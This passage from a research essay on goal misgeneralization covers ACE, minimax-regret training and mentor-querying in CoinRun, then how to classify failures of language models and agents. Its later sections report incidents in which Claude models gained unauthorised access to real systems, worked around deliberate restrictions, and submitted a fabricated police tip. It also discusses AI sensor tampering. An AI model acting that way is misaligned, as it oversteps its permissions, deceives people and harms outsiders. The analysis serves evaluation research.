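Here ℓ is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the stated answer. The first sum covers the k examples on which classifier 1 leans most towards "no" and classifier 2 towards "yes". The second covers the k examples where they lean the other way. In the warehouse, k would be 5. The other 90 objects don't enter the sums, so the rules aren't trained to disagree about them.

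Small initial differences can grow into two distinct rules in this way, but people would not necessarily recognise those rules. Daniels and colleagues rely on the fact that confident answers push the boundary between "yes" and "no" into regions with few examples, and they assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie there too. That assumption plays the same role as "simple" in Armstrong's definition and is just as open to dispute.

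They tested the methods on six sets of images and texts, varying the mix rate from 0.1 to 1. ACE did better than its rivals when the stated bound was true and fairly close to the real mix rate. With the bound at 0.5, it did badly whenever the concepts separated less often than that. A further test used photographs in which the kind of bird usually, but not always, matched the background. Both classifiers trained only on bird labels, yet one identified the bird in 92.8% of test images and the other identified the background in 90.7%.

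Daniels and colleagues calculated such scores by using the correct test labels to match each classifier with a concept. The scores therefore measure whether the intended rule was among those the method found, not whether anyone could have picked it out without those labels.

### Two reward functions for CoinRun

Armstrong and colleagues applied ACE to CoinRun in 2023. The labelled data came from ordinary levels, where the coin is at the right-hand end, and recorded which situations had earned a reward. Each item was the last two images from the game, with a bar across the top whose shade of grey encoded the agent's action. For the unlabelled data, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin in a random place. It moved mainly right, saved the images from the first 50 time steps, and received no reward information.

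From the two sets, ACE produced two candidate reward functions. R₀ corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and R₁ to getting the coin. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of R₀ and R₁. For a second agent, a person would look at a high-scoring image for each function and choose the one that showed success. With R₁ selected, this agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, using R₁ in place of real rewards.

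| Agent | Share of 50,000 test levels in which it got the coin | Points above the crude program |
|---|---|---|
| Crude program that moves right | 55.50% | 0 |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE agent with R₁ selected | 71.70% | 16.20 |

The ACE agent's behaviour supports the scores. In a level where the standard agent jumped up and down against the end wall, the ACE agent turned back for the coin. In another level, where monsters stood behind the coin, the standard agent stayed at the left, while the ACE agent jumped straight to the coin, which ended the level before the monsters mattered. Langosco and colleagues would count getting stuck as a capability failure, but here an agent with a different goal didn't get stuck.

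Averaging is a reasonable way to be cautious in CoinRun because the two goals are compatible. If the coin lies halfway along, getting it earns half a point and ends the level. To earn the full point, the prudent agent has to go to the end first and then come back for the coin. The longer trip gives monsters more chances to kill it, which may explain part of the gap between the two ACE agents.

Averaging is less safe when the goals conflict. Suppose one action scores 10 under the first candidate goal and −4 under the second, while another action scores 2 under both. The first action has the higher average, 3 against 2, but it does harm if the second goal was the intended one. A more cautious rule would compare each action's worst score and choose the second action. Both rules require the candidate goals to share a scale, since multiplying one reward function by ten can change the decision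 without changing how that function ranks the actions.

The evidence for ACE as a remedy is thin. Armstrong and colleagues call generalisation in one test environment "a good start", and the algorithm they used was proprietary. The final ACE agent had also practised on the new kind of level, which the standard agent had not. This practice was short compared with the original 200 million steps, but giving another agent the same practice with R₀ as its reward would have shown how much the practice helped. The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28.3% of levels, and the score doesn't show how many of those misses were deaths on the way to the coin.

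### Knowing which goal was meant

The 50 unlabelled levels showed that "coin" and "right-hand end" had split, but not which one the designers wanted. Someone had to supply that information by choosing an image.

In a Fortune article on ACE, Kahn (2023) does not distinguish noticing that the goal has split from finding out which goal was meant. He describes ACE as testing which hypothesis best accounts for the new data, but the new levels contained no rewards, so R₀ and R₁ accounted for them equally well. He also reports that Armstrong saw good progress with half as many new levels and hoped eventually to need none in advance. With fewer levels, the agent would notice the split sooner, but it would still need to find out which goal was meant.

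A single answer was enough in CoinRun because the question was well chosen. *Diversify and Disambiguate* gives a formula for choosing the best of N classifiers with labels for randomly chosen examples from the new setting. The number of labels required is

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best classifier and the next best, and δ is the acceptable chance of choosing wrongly. For two classifiers and a 5% chance of error, a difference of 0.5 requires 36 labels and a difference of 0.1 requires 877. Most random examples are wasted when the rules rarely disagree. If the detector instead asks about a case on which two rules disagree, one reliable answer eliminates one of them. With more candidates, each yes-or-no answer can be sure of eliminating at most half, so choosing among eight may take three questions.

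Background knowledge can sometimes replace the question. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on measurement tampering, where an AI may interfere with the sensors that report on its work. In trusted data, the rules "the sensors report success" and "the task succeeded" always agree, but they disagree when an agent fakes the readings. In these datasets, no agent tampers when the task has succeeded, so whenever the rules disagree, the correct verdict is failure. Knowing this is enough to select the right rule without further labels. On one of the two datasets, which concerns a diamond in a vault, ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialised method. On the other, it did worse than that method but clearly beat the baselines.

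Armstrong and colleagues expect an agent will eventually be able to choose between its candidate rewards by itself. To do so, it would need something comparable to the fact about tampering, such as an assumption about what designers usually want.

### Training on the levels with the greatest regret

ACE deals with an agent that has stopped receiving rewards. If the designers can still give correct rewards in the situations where two goals separate, they can make training concentrate on those situations. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues study this approach in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They begin with a true goal and a proxy, and classify levels by how well perfect pursuit of the proxy serves the true goal:

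- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible score on the true goal.

Their main example is a mouse in a maze. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top left corner. Levels with the cheese in that corner are non-distinguishing, and most others are distinguishing. In a *proxy-distinguishing distribution shift*, the share of distinguishing levels rises from α in training to β after release. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

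Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in one training level in 1,000, and the mouse earns 1 for reaching it. A mouse that always goes to the corner then averages 0.999. Real training never finds the perfect policy, and if it accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best average, it may accept this mouse. The paper's first theorem generalises the example. If α is no larger than the tolerance ε, some policy passes training but, after release, pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than βC short on the true goal. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

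The remedy uses regret, which on a single level is the best possible score minus the policy's score. In *minimax regret* training, an adversary picks the levels on which the agent's regret is greatest, and the agent trains to minimize that regret. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 on most levels and 1 on the rare one. Once the adversary has found the rare level, it can present that level repeatedly, so the mouse's average regret is 1 instead of 0.001.

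The second theorem is that a policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best possible score after release, provided the new levels come from the set the adversary could choose from. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any selection of levels from the set, including those it meets after release.

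An adversary that looked for low scores would do worse. If walls cut off the cheese, every policy scores 0, and the adversary could keep choosing that maze forever. But the regret in an impossible maze is 0, because no policy could have done better.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested three grid games: the mouse and the corner, a mouse with cheese that usually lies on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. Ordinary training, on a fixed mixture of levels, produced goal failures in the first and third games until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough to prevent them, so the 2% that sufficed in CoinRun does not hold generally. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods prevented goal failures when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The most advanced method, which edits high-regret levels to make similar ones, was robust in all three games even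 with one distinguishing level in 100,000 when the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level.

If the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, the adversary had none to choose, so the methods failed unless the edits could create them.

The need for exact regret is another weakness. The researchers could calculate the best score in a small maze, but *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that doing so in a complex environment would require the optimal policy, which nobody has. A practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average from the highest score it has ever achieved on the level. If an agent could open three chests in a level but always opens exactly one, its estimated regret is 0, although its real regret is two chests. In Keys and Chests, errors of this kind misled the adversary, and the most advanced method did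 worse than ordinary training when it used the practical estimate.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) seeks better estimates of regret. *Dreaming in Code* instead favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but has not mastered. This avoids estimating regret, but it might pass over the levels that matter here, where the cheese is displaced, because a mouse that never goes to the cheese never solves them.

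Regret doesn't distinguish a lack of skill from a wrong goal. A mouse that gets lost and a mouse that heads for the corner both earn less reward than they could, and the adversary will train both on the levels where this happens. This helps training because nobody has to label the failure. But every regret calculation uses the true goal, so the designers must already have a reward function that is correct in the levels where the true goal and the proxy differ. Neither the agent nor the adversary needs to be told what the proxy is, although the definitions take both goals as given.

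Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge the assumption about rewards, and suggest that future methods might treat the true goal as uncertain in rare levels. The assumption holds in a maze, where the program records the position of the cheese. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers how to get an AI to answer questions truthfully even when they are too hard for people to evaluate. The assumption fails there, because designers can't score the answers to such questions and so can't include them in training. If "answer truthfully" and "answer as a person would judge correct" lead to different answers only on those questions, an adversary that selects training levels has no correct rewards to use.

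### Asking a mentor

An agent in use could ask for help with disputed cases if it could recognise them. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained one agent on the usual levels and an expert on levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help during the test, the expert chose its next action. They ran each method for deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared the methods at equal rates of asking.

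Five of the methods relied on the agent's uncertainty about what to do. Under one of them, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold taken from the training levels. All five did better than having no help. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and the level had not ended, and rarely when it came to the coin.

Two more methods used Deep-SVDD, an anomaly detector that scores how much an input differs from those in training. One applied it to the image on the screen and did barely better than the uncertainty methods. The other applied it to the signals in the agent's next-to-last layer and did better. Trinh and colleagues then had the agent ask for help at random, with a fixed probability at each step. This clearly beat the uncertainty methods and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. They suspect it did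 well because it spread the requests over the whole level, so the expert could steer the agent before it passed the coin.

In later work on CoinRun and a maze, the same group found that asking for help after spending a while on a level without solving it worked better than sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar input. This simple heuristic needs no information about the coin. It works in these games because an agent that misses the coin usually has time to go back, but asking for help after an irreversible mistake is no use.

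To find out how well any method could do, Trinh and colleagues also trained two asking policies directly on the test levels. The policy given the screen asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy given only the agent's next-to-last layer asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had apparently learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Both policies did far better than any other method.

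The researchers suggest that the CoinRun agent's internal signals do not represent the coin at all. This is some evidence that the agent cannot tell the coin from the scenery, which would make its failure look more like a capability failure. But the evidence comes from only one layer near the end of the network. Earlier layers might detect the coin and later ones discard that information, which could well happen in an agent that is indifferent to coins.

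### Unfamiliar input and ambiguous goals

These detectors measured how unfamiliar a level was, when they needed to measure whether the possible goals still required the same behavior. A new background pattern makes a level look very unfamiliar, but if the coin is still at the end, "get the coin" and "reach the end" require the same behavior. Moving the coin to the middle of a familiar level changes only a few pixels, but the two goals then require different behavior. An anomaly detector that weighs all pixels alike will react more strongly to the new background.

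Uncertainty about actions also differs from uncertainty about goals. An agent that has learned to run right is confident as it approaches the coin, because only one goal influences its choice. It becomes uncertain at the wall, where its usual behaviour stops working. A detector that tracked both candidate goals, running right and getting the coin, could find the conflict as soon as the coin came into view. Any request for clarification could wait until the agent reached the coin, since running right serves both goals up to that point.

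The same confusion can affect how researchers choose a method for deciding when to ask an expert for help. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods across 19 environments. None was consistently best, and all fell far short of the best possible policy. To choose a policy before the test, they simulated the test on training levels, with a deliberately weakened agent as the novice and the fully trained agent as the expert. They found this effective across many environments, but it mainly simulates a lack of skill. In the original CoinRun levels, the coin is always at the end, so the simulation could not produce a run in which the novice reached the end and missed the coin. A policy could therefore do very well in the simulation without ever reacting to a misplaced coin.

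### Goals that are not on the list

Detection by disagreement depends on the list of candidates. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* finds that such methods are highly sensitive to their unlabelled data, which affects the rules they separate. Daniels and colleagues add that their classifiers may learn to disagree over an unrelated feature while still fitting the labelled data. The detector would then flag an irrelevant distinction and could miss the one that matters.

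An agent may also have goals from earlier training that its latest training data don't suggest. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, researchers trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained many of them on a second object. They tested each agent's choices between pairs of objects and gave each object a score for that agent. These scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of unseen pairs. Agents tended to choose by shape more than colour. Those trained on a second object still valued features of the first, even when the second object did not share them.

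An agent trained first on diamonds and then on crosses might therefore still pursue diamonds. A detector that fitted candidate goals only to the second stage would be unlikely to include "reach a diamond". The researchers also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training stages. Its predictions could help fill in the list of candidate goals, although they concern what the agent will pursue rather than what its designers intended.

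Armstrong returned to the problem in *Value generalisation 2* (2026), which treats noticing that a situation is new and finding the features that matter in it as separate skills. He thinks current AI lacks the second. His example is the story in which Plato defined a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the scene to the language model Claude Fable 5 without using the word "chicken", saying that Diogenes was gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model concluded that the fellow was clearly human and recommended that Diogenes use a chicken instead. It could have listed many rival definitions of "human" based on size, pallor and stupidity without considering that the fellow might be a bird.

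The coin could be missing from a detector's list of candidate goals in the same way. ACE worked from images of the game, which show the coin. If a detector instead built its list from the internal signals that Trinh and colleagues examined, and those signals do leave out the coin, the list might include "go right", "reach the wall" and "get past the last ledge", but could not include "get the coin". The detector would then report nothing when the agent ran past a coin.

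A person who answers the detector's queries can add a missing feature only if they know about it and receive a query. In Armstrong's example, all the rubes in training contained palladium. Suppose the designers needed the palladium without knowing it, and a new rube contains vanadium but is still a smooth, dark, red cube. Every candidate based on colour, texture, shape or glow gives it the same score as the training rubes, so the detector finds no disagreement and sends no query.

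## Evaluating the failures of language models and agents

In a maze with cheese, an agent has only a few possible goals, and researchers can tell them apart by moving the cheese. But language models take instructions in ordinary words such as "helpful" and "permitted", each of which covers many features that usually go together. Evaluators still have to decide what kind of failure they have seen, because the fix may be to retrain the model's goals, improve its skills or rewrite its instructions.

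### A redundant question

Shah and colleagues found an early example in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt containing ten sample dialogues, without training it further. In each dialogue, a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as j + o − 6, and the computer asks for the value of each letter before answering. Every sample has exactly two unknowns. The prompt begins with a description of the computer, which can handle "zero or more unknown variables" and gives the answer once it knows all their values.

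The researchers then tested expressions with zero, one, two or three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each. At each point in a dialogue, they measured how probable it was that Gopher would continue with a question ("What's …") or an answer ("The answer is …"). They reported these probabilities only in a chart, without the figures. Gopher handled one and three unknowns correctly, but when there were no unknowns, it asked a redundant question. For example, when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the correct answer after the user told it that 6 was 6.

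At least three rules fit all ten samples, and they require different numbers of questions elsewhere.

| Rule | No unknowns | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for each unknown | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Always ask two questions | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ask for each unknown, but ask at least one question | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Gopher's usual behaviour matches the last rule. Shah and colleagues call this a goal failure, with "query the user at least once" as the behavioural goal. Gopher's arithmetic supports this classification, since it got the right answer in all three dialogues they print that have no unknowns. It was less reliable elsewhere, and in one dialogue it evaluated 6 + u as −4 instead of 2 when u was −4. That looks like an ordinary capability failure, because no obvious alternative goal would explain it.

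The redundant question could also be a capability failure. In all ten samples, a question follows the user's request, and Gopher may have continued this pattern without working out whether 6 was an unknown. The opening description covered the case of zero unknowns, so Gopher arguably misunderstood its instructions. On this reading, "ask at least once" describes a pattern in the text.

Further tests could favour one reading. If Gopher answered a direct question by stating that 6 needs no value, but still requested one during the task, a failure to recognise numbers would be a poor explanation. Shah and colleagues count rewording a prompt as tuning, so if adding one example without unknowns to the prompt fixed the problem, then by their definition Gopher was already capable of the task. They report no such trial.

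Victoria Krakovna described a similar difficulty in her interview with Hadshar. She said that deciding whether some examples from language models show specification gaming or a capability failure involves "a bit of a judgment call". Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective but not its purpose. Hadshar applies the remark to models that produce falsehoods after training to predict text, since a false sentence may be a good prediction of what people write or simply a mistake. Krakovna's remark was about specification gaming, not goal misgeneralization, but elsewhere in the interview she called the latter term "maybe more" a shorthand, because a system might just be following the wrong heuristic, which is a good description of Gopher.

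### Systematic and erratic error

An evaluator might hope to avoid this judgement by measuring how consistently a model fails. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, propose such a measure. They associate consistent errors with pursuit of a wrong goal, and inconsistent ones with a "hot mess" that serves no goal. They run the same model on the same question many times and divide its average error into two parts:

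error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how far individual answers scatter around their own average. Over a set of questions, *error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

It ranges from 0, when the model always makes the same error, to 1, when all the error comes from scatter.

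The simplest of several ways to measure the distances is to write each answer as a list of ones and zeros, with one digit per option, and add up the squared differences. The following figures, which are not results from the paper, illustrate this method for a question with four options, of which A is correct.

| Behaviour over many runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
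| Always answers B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses equally among all four | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Answers A in 90% of runs and B in 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

The last row does not fit the proposed interpretation well. This model's mistakes are all the same, yet 90% of its error counts as variance, because error-incoherence is 1 − q when a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability q. If the same 10% of errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, error-incoherence would be 0.93, which is hardly different. When errors are rare, the measure is therefore weak evidence about whether they share a cause.

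Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included two multiple-choice tests (GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), 500 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its objectives. They normally took at least 30 samples per question. For the multiple-choice tests, they sampled three answers with each of ten different sets of worked examples. For the repairs, they recorded which of a task's unit tests the model's code passed in each run.

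Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took. When the researchers divided answers to the same question into a longer and a shorter half, errors in the longer half were more incoherent, although both halves were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was mixed. Among the Qwen3 models, larger models' errors were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

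In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks of about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers infer that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps. They expect failures of advanced AI on complex tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a stable wrong goal.

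RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that bias due to a lack of ability is not the same as bias due to a bad tendency. The smallest of these networks strayed systematically from the target, but nobody would attribute that to a different goal. He also notes that error-incoherence is a proportion, so a model with very little error of either kind can still score close to 1, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. Finally, he argues that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments, contrary to the emphasis of the abstract.

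A reply on the paper's behalf accepted some of this, agreeing that "coherence" had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. A later version of the paper uses the term "error-incoherence".

The finding about reasoning length also has a rival explanation. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short plausible argument may support only one or two of a question's options, whereas a long one can support more. Longer reasoning would then make any model's answers more varied because of how the questions are built. Comparing long and short answers to the same question does not rule this out. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the incoherent errors have at least three mechanisms, which need different fixes.

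### What consistency can and cannot replace

A model can err systematically without having a wrong goal. A model that has learned a false date will repeat it in every run, and most people would call that a gap in its knowledge. The tumour classifier that relies on rulers is also consistent, but this doesn't settle whether its failure is one of capability or of goal. A wrong goal can also produce varied results. An agent whose goal is to please its user might flatter in one run, invent a source in another and hide a mistake in a third.

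The measure does remove one kind of dependence on the observer. Variance measures how far a model's answers fall from their own average, so two evaluators who disagree about the right answer still compute the same variance. Only bias needs a target, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge. They therefore used tasks with definite targets, and for open-ended safety questions, which had none, they reported only how much the answers varied.

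A CoinRun agent that runs to the wall shows a large bias when we score it against "get the coin", but almost none when we score the same runs against "reach the end". The variance is the same under both goals as long as we record the same outcomes, but which outcomes we record depends on the evaluator's vocabulary. If an agent submits ten false statements in ten runs, each worded differently, an evaluator who records only whether it submitted something false will find no variance, while one who compares the wording will find a lot.

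What changes between runs also matters. Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied its examples and the random choices it made as it answered. Ramanauskas and Şimşek varied the training seed instead, and their agents ended up with different preferences. Each agent could be consistent about its own preference even though the training method did not produce the same preference every time.

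The target can be uncertain too. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's deviation from the training objective and the training objective's deviation from what the designers intended. The two can be hard to separate, as with InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences. OpenAI intended it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop. Shah and colleagues list this as a possible goal failure. They suspect that the training data included few harmful questions, so the goal of giving informative answers fitted the data as well as the intended goal did.

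But OpenAI had told the raters who compared answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the advice to a refusal. If so, the model did what its training rewarded, and the fault lay in the rewards. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for such answers were quite noisy, and Shah and colleagues left the question open. Sampling InstructGPT a thousand times would show how consistently it gives the advice, but not what the raters would have rewarded.

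### A false tip to the police

Agents act on real websites, so their misunderstandings can do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models took unintended actions on outside systems. The models exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and bypassed a tool's limits. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases it has found to be minimal.

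Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page concerned an unsolved homicide and had a police department's form for tips. The model submitted a message suggesting that it had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the website gave no description of a perpetrator. The department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

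Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in or open accounts, buy anything, enter personal data or make destructive submissions. The instructions "did not rule out form submissions". On most pages, an action that breaks none of these rules is also one that the people running the test would accept. But a false tip is "permitted" only if the word means "not on the list of prohibited actions", not if it means "acceptable to whoever wrote the list". Even the first reading is debatable, because someone could reasonably argue that inventing evidence in a murder case is destructive.

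"Example task" may have split as well. A model can fill in a form on a practice page without telling anybody anything, because nobody reads the entry, but when it filled in the form on the police page, it also told somebody something.

The published facts fit several explanations, each with its own label and remedy.

| Explanation | Label | Remedy | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did not realise that people would read the tip | Capability failure | Help it recognise real recipients | It stops when the page makes clear that detectives read every tip |
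| It realised this, but treated whatever the rules left out as permitted | Goal failure | Train it on cases where "not forbidden" and "acceptable" differ | It continues despite the notice, but stops if a rule forbids false statements |
| It usually handles such pages well and slipped once | Capability failure, probably | Add a check before each submission | It rarely repeats the action on the same page |
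| The designers had not decided which forms it could submit | Neither | Decide, and rewrite the instructions | They disagree when shown the case without its outcome |

A blanket ban on forms might well prevent another false tip whichever of these explanations is right, so we could not identify the right one from the ban's success. The ban would also stop the agent from doing harmless exercises. We would learn more by repeating the run with only the notice changed, on a copy of the page that sends nothing to the police.

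### Obstacles and prohibitions

The cases of restricted data also raise the question of what counts as an "obstacle". According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), Anthropic describes most of the incidents as "persistence", meaning that when the model cannot finish a task as given, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. Persistence is often useful in ordinary computer work, where a good agent looks for another route if a file is missing or a connection fails. A requirement to pay or to present a credential also blocks the task, but somebody put it there on purpose.

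If the obstacles in an agent's training were mostly accidental faults, "get past whatever blocks the task" and "get past faults" would have led to the same behaviour. The agent might now mistake a deliberate restriction for a fault, or recognise the restriction and carry on anyway. To tell these cases apart, evaluators could present the same restriction with and without a statement of who imposed it and why. They could also ask the model in a separate conversation whether the action is allowed. If it answers no but goes ahead during the task, it has the relevant knowledge, although it may still fail to apply it in the middle of a long job.

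According to the same summary, Anthropic thinks that stating the target, the permitted actions and the limits of the network more clearly might have prevented some of the failures. That would support treating ambiguous instructions as part of the problem. Anthropic adds that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and on classifiers for unwanted behaviour.

### Did the model think it was part of the test?

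Some earlier, more serious incidents are better evidence because Anthropic changed what the model had reason to believe. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet.

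In a simulation, "the target of the exercise" and "a system that nobody will miss" are normally the same thing, but the error separated them. If a model attacked a real company because it believed its instructions, it would have made a false prediction, largely because of those instructions. Given the asymmetry between predictions and goals, one test is to correct the belief and see whether the behaviour changes.

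In a similar test, Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation, then let Claude Mythos 5 continue. Anthropic reports that the model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm was now more likely. The false belief alone is therefore unlikely to explain the behaviour. It may still have contributed, since a model can think harm more likely and still give considerable weight to having been told that nothing is real.

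Anthropic calls the actions misaligned but narrow in scope. The models pursued no aim other than solving their exercises, and in some cases they tried to stop. Their behavior therefore fits the goal "solve the exercise", with too little weight on harm to outsiders, better than a single wrong goal such as "break into companies". The designers did want the models to solve the exercise, so this would be a goal failure in which an intended goal lacks a limit.

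Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers another set of runs in which such behaviour occurred, from an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately enabled and its usual security safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, about 21%, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

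If we treat these as 43 attempts at one task and score each run as acceptable or not, error-incoherence is 34/43, or 0.79, so most of the error counts as variance. But the figure would be the same if the model had a stable willingness to leave the simulated network and came across an opportunity in only nine runs. To check this, evaluators would need to know how many of the other 34 runs included an opportunity.

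Anthropic's wider search for the earlier incidents covered roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. In most of those transcripts Claude could not have attacked real systems, so the rate of about one in 120 million does not measure its tendency to do so.

The phrase "part of the test" can also cover two separate beliefs, one that the model is being evaluated and one about what the evaluation is for. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use, and found lower success rates in the evaluations for all six. Telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions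 had opposite effects. An evaluator who had varied only the words "this is a test" might have concluded that the model's beliefs about the test didn't matter.

Looking inside a model does not automatically fill this gap. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a score that Anthropic gives when internal signals connect a model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of audit transcripts, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little estimate of how much this recognition improves or worsens the behaviour.

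### Reporting a failure before naming it

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes a safety evaluation, which measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, from a test of specific capabilities. It sums up the safety evaluation as asking whether the model did the right thing with a given input. Someone must therefore settle what the right thing is in situations where familiar features separate. The incidents suggest a way to do this and to report the results so that people who disagree about the label can still use them:

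1. Before testing, write down the intended action for each new combination of features. If the designers cannot agree on one, mark it as undecided.
2. Vary the features independently, including those that affect what the model has reason to believe.
3. Report the number of runs and failures for each combination, without pooling them.
4. Record consistency, harm and the response to tuning in separate columns, and give the label afterwards with the reasons for it.

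A hypothetical agent practises on web forms. Its designers have written that it may submit invented details on practice pages unless a rule forbids using forms, but must never submit them to a real recipient. The "real" pages in the test are copies, so no one receives the invented details. The figures below are also invented. Variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of runs before tuning in which the agent submitted invented details. The tuning used 20 examples from other websites.

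| Page | Rule on forms | Intended action | Submitted | Variance | Harm if real | Submitted after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | None | Submit | 30 of 30 | 0 | None | 30 of 30 |
| Practice | Forbidden | Do not submit | 1 of 30 | 0.03 | Minor | 0 of 30 |
| Real | None | Do not submit | 24 of 30 | 0.16 | Serious | 2 of 30 |
| Real, with a notice that staff act on every entry | None | Do not submit | 22 of 30 | 0.20 | Serious | 1 of 30 |
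| Real | Forbidden | Do not submit | 1 of 30 | 0.03 | Serious | 0 of 30 |

"Submit unless a rule forbids it" predicts the agent's usual action in every row. False submissions fell only from 24 to 22 with the notice, which could easily be chance, so it is a poor explanation that the agent didn't realise people read the entries. A report could reasonably call this a goal failure relative to the designers' written intention. If false submissions had fallen to three with the notice, "capability failure" would have been the better label, and making the pages clearer would have been a sensible remedy.

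The first row is needed because an agent that responded to tuning by avoiding all forms would do perfectly in the other four, even though it had learned "never submit" instead of the distinction between practice pages and real ones. Evaluators would also need to compare the speed of tuning with a suitable control before concluding that the agent already had the skill.

Pooling would hide most of this. Suppose no rule mentions forms, and 95% of an evaluation's pages are practice pages. The overall failure rate would be 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, even though the agent fails in 80% of the cases where the two meanings of "permitted" differ. A detector for disagreement between candidate goals could help evaluators find these cases.

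The harm column is necessary because neither the label nor the variance measures harm. Gopher's redundant question wasted a few seconds of a user's time, however often it appeared. An agent that attacks a real system in one run out of five is much more dangerous, even if four-fifths of its error counts as erratic.

Thirty runs per row are enough to show a large difference, but not to show that a failure never happens. A model that fails 9.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting through 30 runs without a failure. If the runs are independent, the AI Security Institute's nine failures in 43 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% for the underlying failure rate.

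The number of combinations also grows quickly as features are added. Six features with two values each give 64 combinations, which require 1,920 runs at 30 runs per combination. Evaluators will often have to omit some combinations, and they should list which ones, since a failure may appear only when two unusual features occur together.
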